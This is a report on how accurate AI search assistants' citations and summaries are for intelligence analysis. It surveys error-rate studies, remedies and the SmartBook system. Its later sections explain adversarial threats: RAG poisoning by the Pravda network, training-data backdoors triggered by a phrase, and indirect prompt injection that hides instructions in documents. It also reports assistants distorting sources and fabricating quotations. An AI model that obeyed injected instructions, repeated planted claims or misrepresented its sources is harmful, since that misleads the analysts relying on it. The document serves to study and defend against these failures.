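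The scores also depend on the questions. In the 2023 audit, average recall was 58.5% for Google queries that a Wikipedia passage could answer, but 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The researchers suspect that the systems found no page that answered the essay questions directly and made unsupported statements instead. A minister's question about another government's intentions is more like the essay questions.

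### What the remedies can detect

Developers can reduce these errors in several ways. They can require exact quotations, which a program then looks for in the source. They can run an automatic support check, in which another model judges whether the cited passage implies the claim. They can also have the system refuse to answer when the search finds no good passage. The table lists the errors each remedy could be expected to detect, based on how it works.

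| Error | Exact quotation | Automatic support check | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Yes | Yes, if the program opens the source | No |
| The source does not support the claim | Only if someone compares the quotation with the claim | Usually | Sometimes |
| The search missed the decisive document | No | No | Only if the search found nothing useful |
| A caveat or denial is missing | No | Sometimes, if the cited passage contains it | No |
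| The answer merges two events | Sometimes | Often | No |
| An old report appears as current | Only if the quotation includes the date | Only if the program has the date | No |
| The citation came after the answer | No | No | No |
| The source is false | No | No | No |

Exact quotation works well against invented sources and wording, but an accurate quotation can still mislead. For example, a system might quote "the crossing will close" from a sentence that continues "only if the trade talks fail". Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of the extracts in one system and 6.4% in another had lost needed context.

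Copying can also produce an accurate answer to the wrong question. Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, and it copied passages about biological evolution. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision of the four products but the lowest ratings for usefulness. The products are several years out of date, but any system that rewards copying could have the same problem.

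A less strict version of this remedy gives the model original extracts but lets it write in its own words. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" raised recall by about as much. The standard error on each recall figure is around four points, so the gain in recall is less certain than the gain in precision.

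Programs that check whether a source supports a claim can catch errors that testing the link would miss, such as the wrong date for the Amazon case, but they also make mistakes. In a test on 50 sentences, the checker that Hirsch and colleagues built chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time. A program can also miss an error if it checks a claim against the wrong text. In one case the team traced, a search agent invented a claim and later agents repeated it accurately, so checking any later stage against its own input would have found nothing wrong. A check of the finished answer should therefore use the original documents. Even then, as van Dort and Heuss point out, it shows only that a source could support a claim, not that the source led the system to make it.

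Link checkers are simpler and test only whether a web page exists. Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool, and the share of broken links in their answers fell below 1%. The tool does not read the page, so it would pass the Amazon citation. A smaller model used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. An agency would do better to have the software block flagged addresses than to rely on the model to correct them.

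Refusal helps most when the collection doesn't cover a question. Aydin and colleagues combine a language model with a rule-based chatbot that gives expert-vetted answers and can follow rules about when not to answer. The vetted answers include citations but cover only questions the experts anticipated, while the language model can attempt almost anything. Intelligence questions are often new, so an agency could prepare few answers in advance.

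A system that refuses more often does not necessarily answer the remaining questions better. In the 2023 audit, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of queries and perplexity.ai declined almost none, yet their scores for recall and precision were within about a point of each other. Refusal also gives no protection against a convincing false report, including one that an adversary planted, because such a report appears to answer the question. A refusal worded as "The search found no relevant reports" is accurate, but a hurried analyst might take it to mean that nothing has happened.

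### SmartBook and its successors

SmartBook was one of the earliest systems of this kind for intelligence analysts. It writes situation reports, which describe the current state of a crisis for people who must respond to it. Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (*SMARTBOOK*, 2023) built it with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They interviewed ten analysts with military backgrounds before settling on the design, and tested the system mainly on news about the war in Ukraine.

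SmartBook sorts news articles into two-week periods and groups them by event, with one chapter per event. GPT-4 then writes "strategic questions" about the event, such as what motivated a missile attack, and these become the section headings. For each question, one smaller model extracts possible answers from the articles and another scores how well each one answers the question. GPT-4 receives the five best extracts and writes a summary with citations. The analyst can click from a sentence to the claim behind it, the surrounding text and the original article, and can see a rating of the news outlet's political bias.

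SmartBook extracts claims before writing its summaries, which seems to have helped. Human evaluators rated its summaries 4.17 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.77 for summaries that a model wrote directly from whole articles and 3.83 for those from a model with web search. In one example, the model with web search wrongly suggested that Ukraine, as well as Russia, had been using Iranian-made drones.

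In SmartBook's summaries, 97% of sentences had at least one citation, but an automatic checker measured citation recall at 69.2% and precision at 64.7%. Many sentences therefore had a citation that did not fully support them, and an analyst who looked only for uncited sentences would have missed these.

An experienced analyst then edited 94 of the summaries until they met professional standards, leaving 15% of them unchanged. The analyst deleted only about 2% of the text but added material equal to roughly half of it. More than half of the summaries lacked important information, and 18.6% contained something inaccurate. The analyst counted a summary as incomplete when it left out important information that was in the extracts. The paper suggests that the omissions could reflect a cautious system that does not go beyond its evidence. This is too generous, because including information from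 the extracts, such as a denial, would not go beyond the evidence.

SmartBook also did not assess the credibility of its news sources, which American and British standards require analysts to do. Gangi Reddy and colleagues proposed adding a "verification score" for each claim, based on the source's credibility, corroboration from elsewhere and the accuracy of similar past claims. Such a score could help an analyst decide what to check first, as long as it did not count repeats of one original source as corroboration.

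Later projects have applied similar designs to other crises. *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025) describes a RAG system that writes reports for peacebuilding and retrieves new data as a situation changes. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) groups documents by subject, answers questions from them and assembles the answers into a structured summary, much as SmartBook does. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares machine-written situation reports with human-written ones. Its title describes a risk of the whole approach, that a report can look complete without being grounded in its sources.

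A survey of systems for open-source intelligence, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), finds that language models can now draft documents in the form of an intelligence report, and cites one system with 96% citation accuracy. But according to the survey, most papers in the field do not show that a system can produce verified intelligence, and they tend not to distinguish clearly between doing that and drafting a document in the form of a report. The survey also finds broad agreement that report writing should include explicit rounds of revision instead of a single pass.

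In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit proposes research on how to verify that a model's output is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources, as Directive 203 requires. Citation recall and precision partly test traceability. Testing for objectivity would be harder, because the tester would also have to examine the reports the system found but did not use, and those it never found.

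## How often are AI summaries and sourced answers wrong?

In public tests, the citations given by leading AI systems failed to support the attached claims between about one time in eight and well over half the time. The tests used different questions, judges and definitions of error, so an average of their figures would mean little. No intelligence agency appears to have published an error rate for its own system. The closest evidence comes from tests of commercial search assistants, scientific research agents and summarising tools in other public bodies.

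### Search assistants and research agents

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put each of 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, from five companies, within the same 15 days. The questions came from 28 Stack Exchange communities, websites where people answer one another's specialist questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each citing sentence with its page. They could score 761,495 citations this way.

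The judge found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their source. The rate for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. In most of the failures, the claim did not appear on the page at all.

Seo and colleagues also scored whether each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog might suit a cooking question but not a medical one. On this measure 27.1% of citations failed, and models that cited more suitable sources tended to distort them more. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but distorted its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku had the lowest distortion rate, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. GPT-5's pattern is probably more dangerous for an analyst in a hurry, because a list of official sources looks trustworthy and she would have to open them to find the distortions.

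The judge agreed well with the majority of three human annotators, scoring between 0.79 and 0.88 on samples of 200 items for each kind of classification, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A larger problem is that the team could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, mainly because forums block automated visitors. The team therefore treats its failure rates as lower bounds. That seems right for the rate of unsuitable sources, since forums are often unsuitable, but less clearly so for the rate of misreporting, because models may not misreport forum posts more often than other pages.

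Onweller and colleagues, who found that citations got worse with repeated searches, also compared 14 models on 130 research questions, again using a language model as the judge. Nearly all the links worked, and most led to a page on the right topic, but far fewer supported the specific facts they were cited for. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Cited page is on the right topic | Cited page supports the facts |
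|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Under the strict test, a citation failed if the page contradicted the facts or left them out, or if the judge was unsure. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that meant to cite only the last sentence could fail on the earlier ones. The support figures may therefore be somewhat too low, but this would not explain the gap of nearly 40 points between the best and worst models in the table.

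The two studies had different results on whether long lists of citations are a bad sign. Onweller and colleagues found that companies whose models gave more citations tended to have less accurate ones. Seo and colleagues found that as the number of citations in an answer rose, distortion fell from 35% to 28%, but unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. An analyst would be unwise to treat a long source list as a sign of either a good or a bad answer.

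### Medical and scientific sources

Medicine and science are useful test cases because experts can usually establish what a paper claims. *SourceCheckup*, a test of medical answers from AI models, checked whether the cited sources supported each statement. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models had retrieved their sources.

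*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports citation accuracy on a harder task, answering unsolved questions in biomedical research. Three models produced 4,649 citations to papers that exist. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model cited the wrong paper. One model, DeepSeek-V4, supplied more than two thirds of the citations, so the totals mostly reflect its performance.

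The paper found no detectable link between a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. If that holds elsewhere, an analyst who finds an answer sensible and well argued still knows little about whether its citations are correct.

Searching improves the citations models give. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of magnetic materials, tested models answering from memory, after a single search, and as an agent that could search repeatedly. A citation passed if the paper existed, met the study's criteria and supported the claim. The score was 0.425 from memory, 0.812 with one search and 0.867 for the agent, so the first search brought most of the improvement.

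When the models answered from memory, the cited paper's abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of the cases where the judge had an abstract to read. The share was 5% after a single search and 7% for the agent. Such a contradiction is worse than an irrelevant citation. In the Norland case, it would mean citing the customs official's report as evidence of a closure when the report says the minister has shelved the order.

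### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used journalists as judges instead of a language model. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists evaluated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added a slant that the source lacked. On each point they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

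At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Gemini raised the overall rate of significant issues, which would have been about 34% without it. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, at 18% to 22%.

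Many of the factual mistakes came from old information. Three assistants named Francis as pope after his death, and Copilot did so in the same answer that gave the date he died. Asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. An assistant searching an agency's archive, which may hold decades of reporting on one border, would have many chances to make the same mistake.

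Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement inside quotation marks and gave two more quotes that the BBC could not find anywhere. Software that searches the cited source for the exact words would have caught all three.

Every question in the study included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led the assistants to poor sources they would otherwise have ignored. Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with lines from a satirical Radio France programme. An agency tool that can search only the agency's own reports has a similar restriction. The journalists who judged the answers were also assessing how assistants treated the work of the journalists' own employers, and the broadcasters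 used the results to call for regulation. However, the broadcasters published many of the flawed answers in detail, and the faults in those are easy to see.

### Whether newer systems do better

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The first round used paid versions of some products and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

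Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search page, became more accurate but harder to check when Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 searches on behalf of the New York Times. The overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%.

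Multiplying these figures shows that about 54% of the older model's answers (85% × 63%) were both correct and verifiable, compared with about 40% of the newer model's (91% × 44%). The newer model is better for someone who only wants to know the answer, but worse for an analyst who must cite a source for every judgement.

The Miami Herald reports that the answers counted as unverifiable linked to websites that did not completely support the information, so the count includes partial failures. Oumi says on its blog that it used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own program to judge whether the sources supported them, then adjusted the results for mistakes it found when it checked the judges by hand. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". Because the finding about verification came from Oumi's own program, it would be useful for someone else to repeat the study.

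Recent systems also exaggerate what a source shows. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems on open research questions. The systems often claimed that an existing paper nearly matched the question. When the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims (68%). With so few claims, the true rate could be as low as 38%. In most cases the same answer acknowledged that the question was open, so a careful reader had some warning.

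When asked to check their own claims, the systems withdrew 21 of the 26 wrong ones, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. Of the 14 claims left, 5 were wrong, so the error rate fell from 68% to about 36%. In an agency, the equivalent mistake would be an AI answer claiming that an earlier report had already covered Norland's plans for its border, when the report dealt with a different crossing. An analyst who believed it might not ask for new collection.

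Newer model versions don't always score better either. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. An agency that tests a tool once can't assume that the result still holds after the supplier upgrades the model.

### Summaries

A summary can fail by leaving out important information or by making a claim broader than its source, even if it contains no false statements. Far fewer tests check for these faults than check citations.

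The best-known government trial, now dated, took place in 2024, when Amazon tested AI summarising for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation. ASIC staff summarised the same documents.

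According to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, five assessors scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them, though three said afterwards that they had suspected it. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 (81%), and the AI summaries scored 35 (47%). Riotact (2024) quotes the trial report's caution that the trial tested one model at one point in time. The scores measure quality, so 47% does not mean that 53% of the AI's statements were false.

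The assessors' comments, which interest.co.nz reproduces, are more useful than the score. One wrote that the summary missed the nuance of the key issue and that going back to the original would be easier. Another found analysis that "did not come from the document". An analyst who has to reread the original loses the time she spent on the summary.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Australian trial with a current model. The tools have probably improved since then, given that British officials who used Copilot in an observed exercise wrote better summaries than those who worked without it. But an analyst's task is usually harder, because she needs one account of many reports that disagree. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, the agent that combined several sources made far more mistakes than the agents that condensed one document at a time.

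The evidence is mixed on whether omissions are more common than inaccuracies. The analyst who edited SmartBook's summaries of war news found omissions far more often than inaccuracies, while the broadcasters' journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. The difference may come from the standards the judges applied. SmartBook's editor had to bring each summary up to a professional standard. The journalists asked only whether a non-expert would get a complete and fair answer, so they would have counted fewer omissions.

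These studies regularly include examples of overgeneralisation but do not count it separately. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and had staff assess the answers by hand. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In the broadcasters' study, Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. A summary that turned "Norland will restrict lorries" into "Norland will close the crossing" would be the same kind of mistake.

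### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread in error rates comes from how studies define an error. In *OpenBioRQ*, 62.6% of the biomedical citations failed if a partly supported claim counts as an error, but only 15.9% failed if the error has to be a wrong paper. The rate also depends on the judge. A GLM model produced those figures, and with Claude Opus as the judge, the share of wrong papers fell to 10.6%.

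The reported error rate also depends on whether testers count citations or whole answers. Suppose each citation has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that all 12 citations in an answer are right is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so about 46% of such answers would contain at least one wrong citation. The supplier could still truthfully advertise citations that are 95% accurate.

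How often assistants get answers wrong depends heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly, involved several actors over time, or required separating fact from opinion. Most questions that ministers put to intelligence analysts have all three features. Liu and colleagues' early audit of search engines found a similar gap between simple queries and essay questions.

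In August 2026, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots about 30 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots correctly rebutted them about three quarters of the time. Because these questions were built on false claims, the figure does not measure how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary questions.

A sourced answer can be only as good as the sources the system's search finds. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, blogs, social media and company websites made up half of all citations, and differences between providers explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues suggest that these differences reflect each company's search system more than its models. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a comparison by Grossman and colleagues in which three Google products (ordinary search,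 AI Overviews and Gemini) drew on largely different sources for the same 11,500 queries. The overlap between their sources averaged less than 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of ten sources that share three would score 3 ÷ 17, or 0.18.

Refusals can affect the trend in error rates as well as the rates themselves. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests, almost double the 18% of a year earlier. Over the same year, EBU notes, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, which were 69% of the total in 2024, the rate rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%, an increase of about a third.

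The comparison of 14 models has a similar gap, because its accuracy scores cover only the reports the models produced. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most accurate citations but produced a cited report for only 90% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 produced one for every question and Llama 4 Maverick for 30%. Some of the missing reports may have been on the harder questions.

An average can also hide a few very bad answers. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions about UK government services. It concluded that the models were competitive with one another, but high variance and "long tails" undermined trust. An agency may care more about a tool's worst answer on a question that leads to action than about the tool's average.

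### What the figures leave open for classified systems

None of these tests used secret reports, so an agency's system could do better or worse. A closed collection has no advertising and few personal blogs, so fewer of its sources should be unsuitable. But agents and intercepts contradict each other more than encyclopaedia articles do, and the reports use cover names and include caveats that a model can drop. Onweller and colleagues say their test does not cover private document collections. Agencies may also run different versions of the commercial models or set them up differently, and outsiders can't see how.

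The truth is also harder to establish in intelligence analysis than in journalism, where a reporter can look up a fact such as the pope's name. A reviewer with the right clearance can check whether the customs official's report supports a sentence, but nobody may know until January, if ever, whether Norland meant to close the crossing.

The most likely source of published figures is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US agencies. Its REASON programme aims to find more evidence relevant to an analyst's draft, including evidence against it, and to point out weak reasoning. IARPA compares it to a grammar checker and does not intend it to write complete reports. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes a plan for nearly four years of work, in which an independent team would test whether analysts' reports improved.

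A second programme, BENGAL, deals with faults in the models themselves. IARPA's *BENGAL* lists rapid summarising of multilingual material among the intended uses. According to IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes*, such applications must preserve source attribution and "be error free". No system in the public tests comes near that standard. MeriTalk reports that Rick Muller, IARPA's director, said the agency had chosen the research teams and wanted to know to what extent hallucinations can occur. Neither programme appears to have published results.

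An agency could get a first estimate without a research programme by checking a random sample of citations from a tool's real answers. If reviewers checked 400 citations and found 40 unsupported, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about three points. They would have to repeat the check for different kinds of question and after each change of model. They would also need a second test for omissions, in which someone who knows the collection lists the reports a good answer should have used.

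## Can an adversary plant the answer?

Most errors in sourced answers are accidents, but intelligence analysts also study governments that want to mislead them. Someone who manipulates ordinary search results usually wants clicks from as many people as possible. A rival state may only need a few officials to believe a claim for a week, and it can afford to spend heavily to achieve this. Norland's government, for example, might spread rumours of a closure to win concessions in the trade talks, or deny a planned closure until the barriers are in place.

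Planting an answer is easier for a state that knows the question. If Norland learned that foreign analysts were asking about the northern gate, it could publish a document that answered their question. The unidentified hackers who broke into an American open-source analysis system may have learned what analysts were asking.

### Three ways in

The simplest way to plant an answer is to publish large amounts of false material, so that a search finds it and passes it to the model. This does not change the model, so removing the material from the collection solves the problem. The British think tank Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for false material placed on sites that look trustworthy, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

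Tampering with training data changes the model itself, so a false claim can appear in answers even when no document in the collection supports it, and deleting documents from the collection will not remove it. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites joint research by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to affect a model. That experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which is very different from making a model state that Norland will close a border.

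A government can also influence training data by controlling its own press. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. An analyst who asks about Norland in its own language might therefore get a more favourable account of its government than one who asks in English.

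Finally, an adversary can hide instructions to the model inside a document, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The document might contain nothing false about Norland, only a hidden instruction to ignore other sources. This can work because the model receives the analyst's question and the retrieved passages together, and does not reliably distinguish her instructions from those in the passages.

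### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to reach AI systems is by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025), the network writes nothing original and spreads existing claims through sites that seem independent.

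The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's staff write that the sites have no search function, scroll badly and contain obvious mistranslations. They infer that people are not the main audience. That is plausible, though a careless, low-budget operation aimed at people might produce similar sites.

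Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that in a NewsGuard audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to United24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*, the auditors took 15 false claims and put a question about each to every chatbot in three ways: innocently, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to spread it might. This produced 450 answers. The Decoder adds that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%.

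NewsGuard's more recent audits cover false claims from any source, so they do not update the Pravda figure. In January 2026, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

An academic test in April 2025 gave a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

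### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used different questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five from NewsGuard and wrote five about very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three covered well-known claims that the mainstream press had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and no chatbot cited Pravda when answering them.

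The researchers conclude that the chatbots were running into "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, where a search returns whatever is there. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

Obscure questions cannot explain the whole gap, though. The team collected 160 answers to the five NewsGuard questions. Even if all 21 false answers were among them, the rate would have been 13%, compared with NewsGuard's 33%.

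Prompt wording probably accounts for some of the remainder. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions and requested sources, while two of NewsGuard's three phrasings pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. The choice of chatbots also matters, because adding a few could shift the average considerably. In a later NewsGuard audit, according to Mezha, the rate ran from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Alyukov and colleagues also let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, and a chatbot that doesn't search can't retrieve a planted page.

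Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because NewsGuard reported a separate figure for answers that debunked the claim. But NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or scoring rules, so outsiders cannot check how it classified individual answers.

Data voids are a good explanation for when chatbots cite the Pravda network, but a weaker one for most of the false answers in the academic study. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, and about two thirds of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited Pravda. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out hallucination.

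The findings on deliberate flooding and on data voids are also compatible, as Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, argues. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it targets them. A NewsGuard author writing in Lawfare describes planted stories exploiting data voids.

Alyukov and colleagues say that ordinary users are unlikely to meet this problem, because it requires a highly specific question on a poorly covered topic. Intelligence analysts are more likely to meet it, because they ask such questions as part of their job.

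### What happens on obscure subjects

The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and the mainstream press barely covered (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

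When Claude's answers repeated a claim, 28% presented it as true, compared with 48% of Mistral's. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral once replied "Yes" and named only the Russian defence ministry as its source. Over eight attempts, its answers ranged from fully accepting the claim to finding no evidence for it, so an analyst who asked only once would not have known how much the answers varied.

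Chatbots do better on subjects with more coverage. NPR's test put a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives to six chatbots, which debunked most of the narratives. Demos tested claims from a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions, and Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) also covers this. The table compares the results.

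| Test | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pro-Kremlin, some obscure and some well known | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | In the news, from any source | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | From one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim; another 31% used it without giving its origin |
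| NPR, July 2026 | Recent, from three states | About 25% did not fully debunk the claim |
| GDI, 2026 | Little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% to 34% presented it as true |

Other studies count how often chatbots cite state-aligned media. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that major AI platforms do so in most answers about international conflicts. These counts do not measure how often answers are false, since a chatbot may cite a state outlet for a true fact or to report what the state claims.

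### One source that looks like five

Planted material does the most damage when it seems confirmed. This can happen in circular reporting, where one source reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like several sources.

This happened before the Iraq war. In October 2002 the United States obtained documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The following month, a French official told American diplomats that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium there. An ally's judgement now seemed to support the documents. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on pre-war intelligence, the Americans learned on 4 March 2003 that the French had relied on the same documents. Three days later the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. (Britain said its own claim rested on separate intelligence,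 and Lord Butler's 2004 review accepted this.)

Counting copies as independent reports can make an analyst far too confident. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that Norland will close the crossing, or odds of 1 to 4. She then reads five reports of a planned closure, each three times as likely to appear if the plan is real as if it is not. If the reports are independent, she multiplies the odds by three five times, which gives 243 to 4, or about 98%. If all five copy one original, she should multiply only once, which gives 3 to 4, or about 43%. On the British scale, the first result is "almost certain" and the second only a "realistic possibility".

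A system that scores a claim by counting the documents that agree with it will produce the first figure when the second is right. Even a system that doesn't count can make a similar mistake. If it sends the five most similar passages to the model, five copies of one rumour can take all five places, which makes the rumour look well supported and keeps the newspaper's denial from reaching the model.

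Checking one chatbot against another may not expose a planted answer. NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot gave a figure of eight million, citing AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by China. Eight million is just over a third of Taiwan's population of about 23 million, so an analyst who compared the two answers would have found outlets from two countries that appeared to agree. ChatGPT did better on a similar question in NPR's test, noting that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

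### Choosing what the system may read

An agency can limit the search to approved sources or exclude known bad ones. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar (10 in one set and 13 in the other), and the sample was too small to show whether excluding the sites also kept their claims out of the answers.

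Claims from the Pravda network can get past a blocklist. Euromaidan Press reports that the network keeps adding domains, so a list that is complete today may have gaps tomorrow. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. A system that blocks Pravda but reads Wikipedia could still pick up Pravda's claims.

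Filtering can also protect training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions from its training data. An agency that buys a commercial model usually cannot check whether its supplier did the same.

A list of approved sources gives more protection than a list of excluded ones, but it reduces coverage. Although Norland's state newspaper is a poor guide to what Norland will do, it is very good evidence of what the government wants people to believe. An agency that excludes the paper loses that information. Analysts are better served when the agency keeps such material and labels it.

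### Grading sources and tracing copies

Intelligence services were grading sources long before AI. One widely used scheme gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A retrieval system could store these grades with every passage and show them beside each citation. The analyst would see that an answer rested on, say, one usually reliable official and four websites that nobody had assessed.

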